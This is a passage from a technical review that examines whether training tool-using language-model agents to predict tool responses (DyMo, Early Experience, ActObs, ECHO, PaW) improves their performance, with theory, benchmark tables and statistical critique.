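All three arguments suppose that agents act better if they know what their actions do. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this idea to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem would count even a policy that does the same thing in every state as a "model", and proves a more substantial result.

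Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

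√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the bank refuses 60% of a certain kind of payment. The agent can meet its goal either by starting with a balance check and then getting at most *k* refusals in 100 payments, or by starting with a transfer and then getting more than *k*. The transfer is the better start when *k* is small, and the balance check is better when *k* is above roughly 60. The value of *k* at which the agent's first action changes gives an estimate of the refusal rate, even though the agent never makes an explicit prediction. For this refusal rate and δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.10 at *n* = 50 and 0.03 at *n* = 500.

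This theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model, but not that a better world model makes an agent more capable. It holds however the agent was trained, so even an agent trained only on rewards would have a world model if it became this capable. The theorem therefore gives no reason to add a prediction loss. Richens and colleagues caution that they show a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They suggest that since agents cannot avoid learning a model, developers might do better to build one explicitly. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how fast agents learn, which the theorem does not address.

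The theorem's assumptions also fit tool-using language models poorly, because models usually sample their calls at random and a timeout hides the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases for δ below one half, but with goals that refer to the hidden states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world. The theorem also guarantees little about what weak agents have learned. An agent that completes 5% of the tasks a perfect agent would always complete has a δ of at least 0.95, and the error bound of 0.10 in the example rises to 0.44.

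A second theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals depend only on the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities, so it does not need a world model. Tests that grade a single function call are close to this case. The theoretical need for a world model is much stronger for agents that make many calls that depend on one another.

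Real agents are also good at some tasks and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that chooses actions from the current state alone, without randomness, cannot keep to any fixed δ for goals of every length. The paper replaces the global guarantee with a local one. If the agent does well on goals built around a particular transition, its policy contains an accurate estimate of that transition. The paper focuses on individual transitions because success often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of everything else.

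### Accurate about the wrong things

Average prediction accuracy can be a poor guide if only a few transitions matter. For example, if only one of the 100 tokens in a bank's reply shows whether the payment went through, a model could get that token wrong and still predict 99% of the tokens correctly.

| | Probability given to each of 99 routine tokens | Probability given to the decisive token | Total cross-entropy |
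|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11.1 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 6.7 |

Model B has a 40% lower loss and is much worse at predicting what the agent needs to know.

Lambert and colleagues use the term "objective mismatch" for the problem that arises when a developer optimises one quantity in the hope of improving another. They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward that a planner earned by using it. Higher accuracy on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but the trend broke down on data that covered more of the possible states. They then adjusted the last layer of one cart-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any loss of accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and accuracy improved slightly.

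This is strong evidence against using accuracy to choose a model for planning, but weaker evidence against using prediction as an auxiliary loss. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that a planner searches for actions that look good in the model, so its search may favor the few places where an accurate model is wrong. ECHO and PaW don't plan with their predictions, so they can't fail in this way. Even for them, though, a falling prediction loss is not evidence of a better agent.

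Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to transitions near the best known solution. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing a good solution in advance.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define more exactly what a model has to get right. Many planning methods estimate a value *v*(*s*) for each state, the total reward to expect from there. To evaluate a policy, they repeatedly update this estimate to the average of

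*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s′*)

over the policy's actions *a* and the model's predicted next states *s′*. Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this update always gives the same result under both. If all that matters is whether the landlord gets paid, a model with the right probability of payment and invented confirmation numbers is equivalent to a perfect model of the bank.

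Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the best likelihood may not be value equivalent, even when another available model is. In their experiments on small problems, including cart-pole, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when model capacity was low.

However, their theoretical case against full prediction weakens as an agent's work broadens. Each additional policy or value function that a model must support can rule out more candidates, until only the true model is left. An assistant that may have to explain a refusal or dispute a fee needs to anticipate more of the bank's reply than an agent that only pays rent.

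### Competition and dull behaviour

Acting and predicting also share a limited set of parameters. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the two compete more directly in smaller models, which might explain differences between their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. A bigger network may have room to learn both tasks eventually, but individual updates can still conflict. Whenever *G* · *g* is negative, the prediction update undoes some of what the reward update achieves, and a larger λ undoes more.

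An agent could also make its environment easier to predict by doing less. Listing the same empty folder again and again produces perfectly predictable output. Whether training encourages this depends on the gradient. When a policy π generates its own data, its expected prediction loss *L* changes with the parameters in two ways:

∇E[*L*] = E[∇*L*] + E[*L* × ∇ log π(calls)]

The first term improves predictions for calls the agent has already made. The second changes which calls it makes, and gradient descent with this term makes calls with surprising responses less likely. ECHO and PaW use only the first term, so the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw at high weights probably arose indirectly through the shared parameters. Adding prediction accuracy to the reward would introduce the second term. Some methods instead reward prediction error to encourage curiosity, which has the opposite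 problem. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* notes that such agents can waste effort on random or irrelevant details.

Prediction loss on an agent's own attempts may fall because the agent understands its tools better or because it has become repetitive, so a developer who picks the version with the lowest loss may pick the most repetitive one. Testing every version on the same fixed set of transcripts removes this ambiguity.

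## Supervised training on logged calls

Logged calls make it fairly easy to test whether learning to predict outcomes improves an agent. The data does not change during training, so a researcher can train two models on the same calls, one with the prediction targets and one without, and compare them.

### Learning which calls pass

Guo and colleagues ran this comparison on Cohere's R7B, a small language model, using version 2 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They trained one copy on prompts paired with correct calls, and another on the same pairs plus DyMo's triplets of prompt, call and result. In each single-turn test, the model receives a request and a list of tools, then either writes a call or declines, and the benchmark's checker marks the answer.

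| Category | Prompts | Trained on calls only (%) | Trained on calls and results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool fits, so the model should decline | 1,122 | 58.05 | 76.32 |
| A tool fits, so the model should call one | 18 | 70.73 | 63.41 |
| The model must write a specific correct call | 2,501 | 70.26 | 72.88 |
| All categories, weighted by size | 3,641 | 66.50 | 73.89 |

About three quarters of the overall gain comes from prompts that no tool fits. The model trained on results correctly declined about 205 more of these prompts, far too many to be due to chance. The gain on specific calls is only about twice its standard error.

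The fall in the second category means little because the category is small. Guo and colleagues list 18 prompts there, but the two scores match 29 and 26 correct answers out of 41, so the model probably got three fewer prompts right. Still, more correct refusals and fewer correct calls could mean that the model has just become less likely to call tools. The improvement on specific calls suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because the model would fail those prompts if it didn't make a call.

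Cohere's released version of the model, Command R7B, scored 81.02% on the prompts that no tool fits and 76.70% overall, higher than either fine-tuned copy. If the fine-tuning started from a similar model, training on calls alone made it call tools too often, and adding the results data corrected most of that. This would be useful, but a smaller achievement than improving a model that was already good.

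The "state" that DyMo predicts is only the checker's pass or error message, and the checker, unlike a bank's system, has the right answer to compare against. The pass and error labels match exactly the rewards of 1 and 0 that Guo and colleagues use in their later reinforcement learning stage. The model therefore learns more about grading its own calls than about how tools respond.

A more serious worry is that the triplets came from logs of earlier runs on the same benchmark. Guo and colleagues kept benchmark prompts out of the data used to train the model to write calls, and they held out a fifth of the prompts for testing in the reinforcement learning stage. They describe no such separation for the triplets, so the model may have been tested on prompts for which its training data already showed calls failing. This would help most where no tool fits, because the model would only need to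 learn that every call fails. The model trained on results also saw more examples in total, and no control was trained on the same amount of other data.

### Trying calls the expert did not make

Successful demonstrations contain few failed calls to learn from. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Meta and Ohio State University add failures by returning to each state in a demonstration and trying different actions.

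Zhang, Chen and colleagues sample several alternative actions at each step of an expert's demonstration, execute each from the same starting state and record what happens. If the expert paid the rent from savings, one alternative might be to pay from checking, and the bank's refusal would become a training target. The model first learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, for both the alternatives and the expert's own actions. It then learns to imitate the expert's actions, as in ordinary SFT. They call this implicit world modelling because the model uses the same parameters to predict and to act.

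The source of the alternative calls depends on the environment. For the retail tasks in τ-bench, the model in training proposes five calls at each step. The researchers remove the expert's tool from the model's list so it has to try others. In one example, the model calls `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip`, but the real tool has no "and" in its name, so the training target is an error message about an unknown action. In ALFWorld, the researchers pick eight alternatives at random from the permitted actions for each expert step, which turns 21,031 expert steps into 189,279 transitions. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark of holiday itineraries, they execute every valid action.

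This method requires more than ordinary logs because someone has to restore the environment to each expert state before trying an alternative. That is easy in a simulator but impossible with a customer's live bank account.

The table gives success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, a question-answering task scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. In each cell, the left number is for imitation alone and the right number is for prediction followed by imitation.

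| Environment | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 78.1 → 83.6 | 78.1 → 82.8 | 80.5 → 85.9 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 51.6 → 55.5 | 53.9 → 59.4 | 54.7 → 57.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 19.4 → 28.3 | 16.7 → 22.2 | 17.2 → 25.0 |
| Berkeley leaderboard v3 (multi-turn tool use) | 21.3 → 25.3 | 26.7 → 29.3 | 16.0 → 20.0 |
| τ-bench retail (multi-turn tool use) | 24.3 → 26.1 | 33.9 → 38.7 | 35.9 → 40.8 |
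| SearchQA | 38.0 → 39.0 | 39.9 → 40.8 | 41.0 → 44.3 |
| WebShop | 41.8 → 60.2 | 51.6 → 56.2 | 47.3 → 58.6 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 6.1 → 8.5 | 4.2 → 7.3 | 4.9 → 8.5 |

The results have no error bars, and many of the individual gains are so small that neither tool-use benchmark would be convincing alone. Scores on the Berkeley leaderboard move in steps of 1/75, so the gains there are three, two and three tasks. On the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, the gains range from about two tasks to six.

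The consistency is much more persuasive, since all 24 comparisons favour prediction. These are not 24 independent tests, because the three models share each environment's data. But even if we count only the eight environments, and each was equally likely to favour prediction or not, all eight would favour it by chance only once in 256 times.

It is less clear that the improvement came from predicting outcomes. In WebShop, SearchQA and WebArena, the targets are summaries of the response, because the raw pages and documents contain so much irrelevant text. In SearchQA, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that predicting the retrieved documents themselves worked less well. A summary can also contain advice. In an example from the Berkeley leaderboard, the expert moves a file, and the target for sixteen other commands is "Cannot help fulfill the user's task." If the rest of the data looks like this,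 the model learns which commands to avoid, as well as what they do, during the prediction stage.

One baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the alternative actions without their outcomes, training the model to prefer the expert's action to each alternative. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO raised WebShop success from 47.3% to 53.1% and ALFWorld success from 80.5% to 82.8%. That is about half the gain from training on outcome prediction on WebShop and somewhat less than half on ALFWorld. DPO training collapsed within tens of steps, and these scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse, so a more stable version might have scored higher.

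The amount of training is another possible explanation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that all methods had the same budget of updates, but this is hard to reconcile with their ALFWorld data. At the same batch size, one pass over 189,279 transitions takes 4.5 times as many updates as two passes over 21,031 expert steps. However, they chose how long to train the imitation baseline partly from validation results, so training it for longer would probably not have helped much.

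The same study tests a method called self-reflection, in which the model sees the outcomes of the alternatives and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the action. This method doesn't train the model to predict outcomes, so its gains, such as 12.8 to 15.0 points on TravelPlanner, are not evidence for prediction. On both multi-turn tool benchmarks, self-reflection improved scores at least as much as prediction did for all three models, which suggests that prediction may not be the best use of exploratory calls.

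In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) also use exploration to improve the model's actions instead of its predictions. Their agent reviews an attempt, returns to the step where it went wrong and tries again with a short written lesson in its context. They then train the model to choose the revised action without the lesson. They report better results than Early Experience across five benchmarks, including WebShop and ALFWorld. But they ran Early Experience themselves, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method.

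### Unseen settings, fewer demonstrations and later rewards

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models outside the settings of the demonstrations. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, prediction raised success over imitation from 74.2% to 77.3% with Llama-3.2-3B, from 64.1% to 70.3% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.3% to 78.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. The gain was nearly three times as large as on familiar tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, but smaller than on familiar tasks for Llama-3.2-3B.

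On the Berkeley leaderboard, the demonstrations covered only ordinary requests. The harder tests left out a necessary function, left out a necessary argument or added a lot of irrelevant data. The three models' average success rose from 5.3% to 8.9%, from 7.6% to 12.9% and from 6.7% to 7.6%, in the same order. The tests with a missing function are the closest equivalent to DyMo's prompts that no tool fits. The models improved on these tests by only one, four and two tasks out of 75, and all three still failed at least 89% of them.

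Prediction also reduced the need for demonstrations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that, with Llama-3.1-8B, early experience with an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations beat imitation with all of them, and that half were enough on ALFWorld. This saves expert work but not tool calls, since trying eight alternatives per step across half of the ALFWorld demonstrations takes about 84,000 exploratory actions. For prediction, performance kept improving as the number of alternatives per step increased.

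The advantage largely remained after reinforcement learning. After the same GRPO training, the models that had learned to predict led those that had only imitated by 3.9 to 5.5 points on ALFWorld, by 7.0 to 10.9 points on WebShop, and by 2.5 to 5.2 points on average across four SearchQA datasets. On the individual SearchQA datasets, the models that had learned to predict went from leading before GRPO to trailing after it in three of twelve comparisons. On MuSiQue, which also supplied the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B went from slightly ahead to behind, scoring 45.9 with prediction and 47.7 with imitation alone. On Bamboogle, Llama-3.2-3B went from 3.9 points ahead to 4.6 behind. The third deficit, for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, was only 0.2 points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that the gap sometimes narrows but never reverses, which is true of the averages but not of every dataset.

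Some of the benefit remains in larger models. On WebArena-Lite, prediction raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B from 13.3% to 16.4% and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 12.7% to 17.6%, gains of about five and eight tasks out of 165. To save compute, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in the 70-billion-parameter experiments.

### Predicting the responses in the expert's own transcripts

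Unlike Early Experience, ActObs needs no new calls. It only adds the responses already in the transcripts to the training targets. To test it, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one pass over 50,000 terminal trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2. They then trained every model with the same GRPO recipe for 135 steps on 2,392 other terminal tasks. This stage had no prediction loss, so ActObs could affect the results only through the starting model.

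The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with 16 attempts per task. The sequential control in the table was trained for one pass on observations and then one pass on actions. Scores are percentages, shown with one standard error.

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After SFT** | | | | |
| Actions only | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 24.7 ± 1.2 |
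| ActObs | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 22.5 ± 1.2 |
| Observations, then actions | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 0.5 | 24.7 ± 1.6 |
| **After SFT and GRPO** | | | | |
| Actions only | 5.6 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.2 |
| ActObs | 7.2 ± 0.4 | 19.1 ± 1.4 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 27.0 ± 1.3 |
| Observations, then actions | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 16.9 ± 1.0 | 11.9 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.0 |

After SFT and before reinforcement learning, ActObs brought no clear benefit. The 4B models performed almost equally, and at 8B, ActObs was somewhat behind.

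After GRPO, the 4B ActObs model led by 1.6 points at pass@1, about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. Its 1.1-point lead at pass@16 is well within the error. At 8B, ActObs trailed by 1.3 points at pass@1, the same gap as before GRPO, and led by 3.4 points at pass@16. Both 8B differences are a little under twice their standard errors. The evidence for a benefit at 4B is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for a reversal at 8B is only suggestive.

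Even these errors understate the uncertainty, because they cover only chance variation across repeated attempts by the same trained models on the same 89 tasks. They leave out how the results might change with other tasks or another training run. With 16 attempts per task, pass@16 is the share of tasks solved at least once. The 8B ActObs model solved 24 tasks and the action-only model solved 21, with 19 in common, so five were solved only by ActObs and two only by the action-only model. If each of those seven tasks had been equally likely to be solved by either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time.

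Zhang, Makhija and colleagues also retested the 8B action-only model with double the time limit, and its pass@1 after SFT fell from 9.2% to 7.9%. Extra time should rarely hurt, so the drop is probably noise, and it is as large as the pass@1 difference between the two 8B models. The retest had only four attempts per task, though, so it was noisier than the main results.

Varying λ, the weight on observations, gives the 8B result some more support. As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4%, 11.0% and 11.0%. Neighbouring values are too close to distinguish statistically, but the steady trend makes a real trade-off between the two more plausible.

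If this trade-off is real, the 8B ActObs model is the wrong choice for making payments but would be better for work where failed attempts can be discarded. After GRPO, it succeeded in 156 attempts, against 175 for the action-only model. When each model is measured only on the tasks it solved at least once, ActObs succeeded in about 41% of attempts and the action-only model in 52%.

The trade-off did not appear when ECHO, which keeps a prediction loss during reinforcement learning, replaced GRPO. At 8B, ActObs then scored higher at pass@1 (11.4% vs. 9.6%) and slightly lower at pass@16 (24.7% vs. 25.8%), the opposite of the pattern after GRPO. These two results make it hard to say that predicting responses during SFT generally favours variety over reliability.

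The strongest result comes from a different kind of task, the 225 code-editing exercises in six programming languages that make up the Aider-polyglot benchmark. None of them appeared in training. After GRPO, the 4B ActObs model scored 13.9% at pass@1 against 9.7% for the action-only model, a difference of more than four standard errors. At pass@4, it led 25.3% to 20.4%. Before GRPO, ActObs had scored slightly lower than the action-only model, so it did not start with better coding skills.

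This transfer result also depends on model size and the reinforcement learning method. At 8B, the ActObs model's lead over the action-only model after GRPO was only 1.5 points at pass@1 and 0.5 at pass@4, both within noise. With ECHO at 4B, the ActObs model scored 9.1% at pass@1 and the action-only model 10.2%. Repeating the 4B GRPO experiment with several random seeds would be very useful, because much of the evidence for ActObs comes from it.

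### Learning both tasks together or in turn

In Zhang, Makhija and colleagues' experiments, the timing of the prediction task seems to matter. The sequential control trained on the same observations as ActObs, and for twice as long, but after GRPO it performed much like the action-only model at both sizes. Another variant used the joint loss for the first 100 of 781 steps and trained on actions alone for the rest. At 8B, its pass@8 after GRPO was 19.1%, compared with 23.6% for full ActObs and 21.0% for the action-only model. The later training on actions may have overwritten what the model learned about outcomes.

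An 8B model trained first on actions and then only on observations solved no Terminal-Bench tasks, and neither did a model trained only on observations. Presumably these models had learned to write terminal output where a command should go. A model trained to predict observations still needs training on actions, either at the same time or afterwards.

The failure of the sequential control seems to conflict with Early Experience, where training on prediction and then imitation helped in every environment. *From Word to World* (2025) uses the same order. It first trains the model on 1,000 trajectories to predict the next response and whether the episode has ended, then trains it on actions in the ordinary way.

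The difference may lie in the data. The sequential control learned only from responses to the expert's own commands, all of which reappeared as context during imitation training. Early Experience added the results of other actions at each step, sometimes eight or more, that were not in the demonstrations. It also trained and tested mostly within the same simulated environments, whose rules a model can learn in advance. If so, a separate prediction stage helps when it adds new information about failed calls, but adds little when it repeats the expert's transcript. No experiment here tests this directly. A direct test could train on Early Experience's transitions either jointly with imitation or before it, with and without the alternative actions.

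### What changes inside the model

To explain why similar scores after SFT could lead to different results after GRPO, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues measured the gradients of the action loss and the observation loss at checkpoints throughout SFT, using the same 256 held-out trajectories. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, fell from 0.83 to about zero within 10 to 20 steps.

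At first, learning to imitate the expert also improves the model's predictions, probably in part because both tasks need the same basic features of the transcripts. Soon afterwards, a small update for one task has almost no direct effect on the loss for the other. This fits the similar benchmark scores after SFT, and it means that training on prediction neither hindered imitation nor helped it much. These results don't show whether prediction updates improve the agent's true success rate, which the imitation loss does not measure.

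Under action-only training, the observation gradient grew to about 41 times the size of the action gradient. Under ActObs, it stayed at about half the size of the action gradient. Much of the 41-fold ratio came from the action gradient shrinking as the model became good at imitation. The model's predictions of terminal output could still improve considerably.

On 300 held-out trajectories, the action-only model predicted observations less accurately than the base model at most positions in the response. The ActObs model improved on the base model. Some of its gain came from predicting the fixed header at the start of every response, but it also predicted shell prompts and error lines better. Ordinary SFT therefore teaches a model which commands an expert would type but makes it worse at predicting their output.

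This is the study's most interesting finding, and it does not depend on a handful of benchmark tasks. Its implications for behaviour are less certain. A model may lose some ability to predict the wording and layout of terminal output but still predict correctly what the commands do. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues suggest only that the loss may partly explain the weaker results after reinforcement learning.

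The paper's other explanation concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After GRPO, the 8B ActObs model had an average entropy of 0.779 on its own attempts, against 0.716 for the action-only model. The two had about the same entropy at the start of a command, but ActObs had higher entropy in the later parts, such as arguments, options and file paths. GRPO also changed ActObs less than it changed the action-only model, which left more of its original alternatives available.

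Randomness alone does not explain the 8B result. The researchers raised the action-only model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched that of ActObs. The action-only model's scores changed by at most 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks. Models trained with ECHO had even higher entropy but solved fewer tasks than ActObs with GRPO. A control with mismatched responses had similar entropy after SFT but performed much worse.

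One task that only the ActObs model solved after GRPO illustrates this variety. The agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more than the default 128 MB of memory. It tried twelve different launch commands, half of them with 128 MB, before succeeding with 1,024 MB. It had already tried 1,024 MB once and gone back to 128 MB. An agent that could foresee the effect of too little memory would not have searched this way.

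A blinded review of 12 successful attempts, on tasks where the methods differed, also suggests that ActObs helped in these cases more by widening the agent's search than by improving its foresight. Eight attempts succeeded because the agent carried out a shared procedure with mistakes that were less correlated across attempts, two because it tried different parameter values, and two because it persisted.

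## Predicting responses during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each model generates its own training data, so an extra loss that changes its early behaviour also changes the calls and responses it learns from later. Two runs can diverge because of this effect or by chance, so repeated training runs are more important here than with logged data.

### Single function calls

The simplest experiment extends the DyMo comparison to reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues started with their two supervised models, one trained on calls only and the other on calls and results. They trained each further by reinforcement learning, once with the prediction loss and once without it, and tested the four resulting models on 683 prompts held out from this stage. The table gives the share of correct answers, weighted by category size.

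| Supervised stage | No prediction during RL (%) | Prediction during RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 80.22 | 83.16 |
| Calls and results | 81.99 | 86.68 |

The model that learned to predict in both stages answered about 44 more prompts correctly than the model that never did. The two models in each row had the same supervised training, so the difference between them comes from either the prediction loss during reinforcement learning or chance. The model trained with that loss answered about 20 more prompts correctly in the first row and 32 more in the second. The standard error of such a difference is about two percentage points, so the first gain is weak evidence and the second is fairly good. Any test prompts among the supervised triplets would not bias these two comparisons, because the models in each row either both saw the same triplets or both saw none.

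During reinforcement learning, 43 of the 44 extra correct answers gained from prediction were specific function calls. In the supervised stage, prediction had mostly taught the model to decline when no tool fitted. Reinforcement learning had already taught every model to decline about 90% of such prompts, so prediction had little left to improve there.

Prediction during reinforcement learning also raised pass^k at every *k* that Guo and colleagues tried, so the models became more consistent. But it didn't replace training on the logged triplets. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had never seen the triplets still predicted results less accurately than the model trained on them had before reinforcement learning began.

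### ECHO on terminal tasks

A single function call gives the model only one response to predict. Shrivastava and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested ECHO on terminal tasks in which the agent can issue up to 16 commands. They trained on 8,770 tasks in data processing, system operations and software development, keeping only those that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts.

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT, a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by the stronger model GLM-4.6. They trained each model for 500 steps with GRPO alone and, in a separate run, for 500 steps with ECHO, using the same recipe.

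The main results are for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. The table converts the published percentages into successes out of 445 attempts.

| Starting model | Before RL | After GRPO | After ECHO | Tasks solved at least once, GRPO → ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 (1.57%) | 12 (2.70%) | 23 (5.17%) | 8 → 12 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 25 (5.62%) | 34 (7.64%) | 35 (7.87%) | 16 → 16 |
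| Qwen3-14B | 19 (4.27%) | 23 (5.17%) | 48 (10.79%) | 12 → 17 |

ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score at 8B and 14B, as Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise, but the counts are small, and the best of these models still failed in 89% of its attempts. The paper gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for these scores, so the standard error of a difference is about 2.1 points. The 14B gain is therefore 2.6 standard errors, and the 8B gain only 1.2. The 8B figure is probably too low, since very low success rates vary less, but even a simple binomial calculation puts that gain just below two standard errors. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another random seed.

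ECHO beat GRPO more consistently on the three internal test sets, winning all nine comparisons. On 100 tasks held out from the training collection, it raised success from 54.9% to 63.7% for the 8B model, from 63.5% to 73.1% for the model with demonstrations and from 60.3% to 65.0% for the 14B model. The gains on the two less familiar sets ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points. The researchers estimate the uncertainty of a 100-task average at about 2.5 points, so most of the evidence comes from the first set.

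The model with demonstrations had the largest gain on the held-out training tasks, 9.6 points, but only one more success on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Chance may have obscured a real improvement of a few points. But Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found no benefit there either in their ActObs experiments, which also began with supervised training. Their 8B model trained on actions alone scored 12.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after GRPO and 9.6% after ECHO. Together, these results make it doubtful that ECHO helps on difficult tasks once a model has learned from good demonstrations.

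ECHO's agents also often finished sooner. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the share of attempts that hit the 20-minute limit fell from 19.8% to 9.0% for the 8B model and from 45.2% to 24.7% for the model with demonstrations. The drop in timeouts doesn't explain the pattern of successes, since the model with demonstrations had about 91 fewer timeouts and one more success, while the 14B model timed out slightly more often and had 25 more successes.

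### Better predictions and better actions

To check that ECHO improves prediction, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well each model predicted terminal output in 2,168 attempts by a different model, Qwen3-32B. They used another model's attempts so that an agent could not score well just by becoming repetitive. GRPO alone barely changed the cross-entropy of the predictions, but ECHO lowered it on all three test sets.

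| Source of the tasks | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Development set | 0.46 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.31 |
| Easier Terminal-Bench-style tasks | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.23 |

A cross-entropy of 0.29 corresponds to a typical probability of 75% for the true token, and 0.07 to 93%. On the development set, the 8B model's typical probability rose only from 63% to 73%. Much of what the models learned therefore seems specific to the kinds of tasks they trained on, though some of it carried over.

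Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the 14B model gained more on Terminal-Bench 2.0 because a larger network can learn more general facts about terminals. The table gives this little support, since the 14B model's predictions improved less than the 8B model's on every set and ended at about the same level. Either average cross-entropy does not capture what mattered for the harder tasks, or the difference in gains was partly due to chance.

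The paper also tests whether ECHO can replace expert demonstrations. On the held-out training tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 63.7% with ECHO, compared with 63.5% for the model trained on demonstrations before GRPO. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GRPO alone had 12 successes, ECHO had 23, and demonstrations followed by GRPO had 34, so ECHO closed half the gap. The paper reports that ECHO recovered 103.9% and 88.9% of the benefit of demonstrations on the other two sets, but these percentages are much less precise than they look because the benefit itself was only 2.6 and 2.2 points.

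Shrivastava and colleagues take this to mean that ECHO teaches one part of the expert's skill, familiarity with terminals. If so, ECHO should add little to a model already trained on the demonstrations, and this was the case on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the held-out training tasks, however, demonstrations alone added 8.6 points to GRPO's score, ECHO alone added 8.7, and the two together added 18.2. On those tasks at least, ECHO seems to teach something the demonstrations did not.

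### Training with no reward at all

ECHO combines the prediction loss with a reward that can correct it. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested training without the reward by taking their strongest 8B model, removing the GRPO loss and continuing for up to 100 steps. The agent still attempted tasks and ran commands, but it learned only to predict the responses and received no signal about whether an attempt had succeeded.

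| Tasks | Attempts used | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | All | +3.8 |
| Python script writing | Only those with valid tool calls throughout | +10.0 |
| Development set | Only those with valid tool calls throughout | +5.2 |
| Easier Terminal-Bench-style tasks | Only those with valid tool calls throughout | −3.9 |

The ten-point gain is large given that the agent had previously solved only about 11% of the Python tasks. The agent trained on 828 of these tasks and was tested on 100 others. The gain is also the most direct evidence that training on prediction can improve the choice of actions, because the agent received no other updates.

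The other gains are less certain. The reported figures are the best change during the extra training, which makes the gains look larger, and the paper describes separate training and test tasks only for the Python set. The filter also matters because, on the harder tasks, the agent often produced malformed calls or got stuck in loops, and the researchers found that without the filter it could learn to model its own failures. Checking that calls are valid needs no reward, but it is still a form of quality control.

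Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the method worked on the Python tasks because an error in a script usually points to the line that needs changing, while the tasks where performance fell depend more on files and processes that the terminal doesn't show. This fits the earlier argument that a model trained with a prediction loss learns only the consequences that later responses show. But they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and one success and one failure can't confirm it.

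### PaW on household tasks, shopping and search

Lu and colleagues tested PaW on ALFWorld, WebShop and questions that require a search engine. They combined it with GRPO and with GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that also compares individual steps across attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations where the paper reports them. The search scores are averages over seven datasets.

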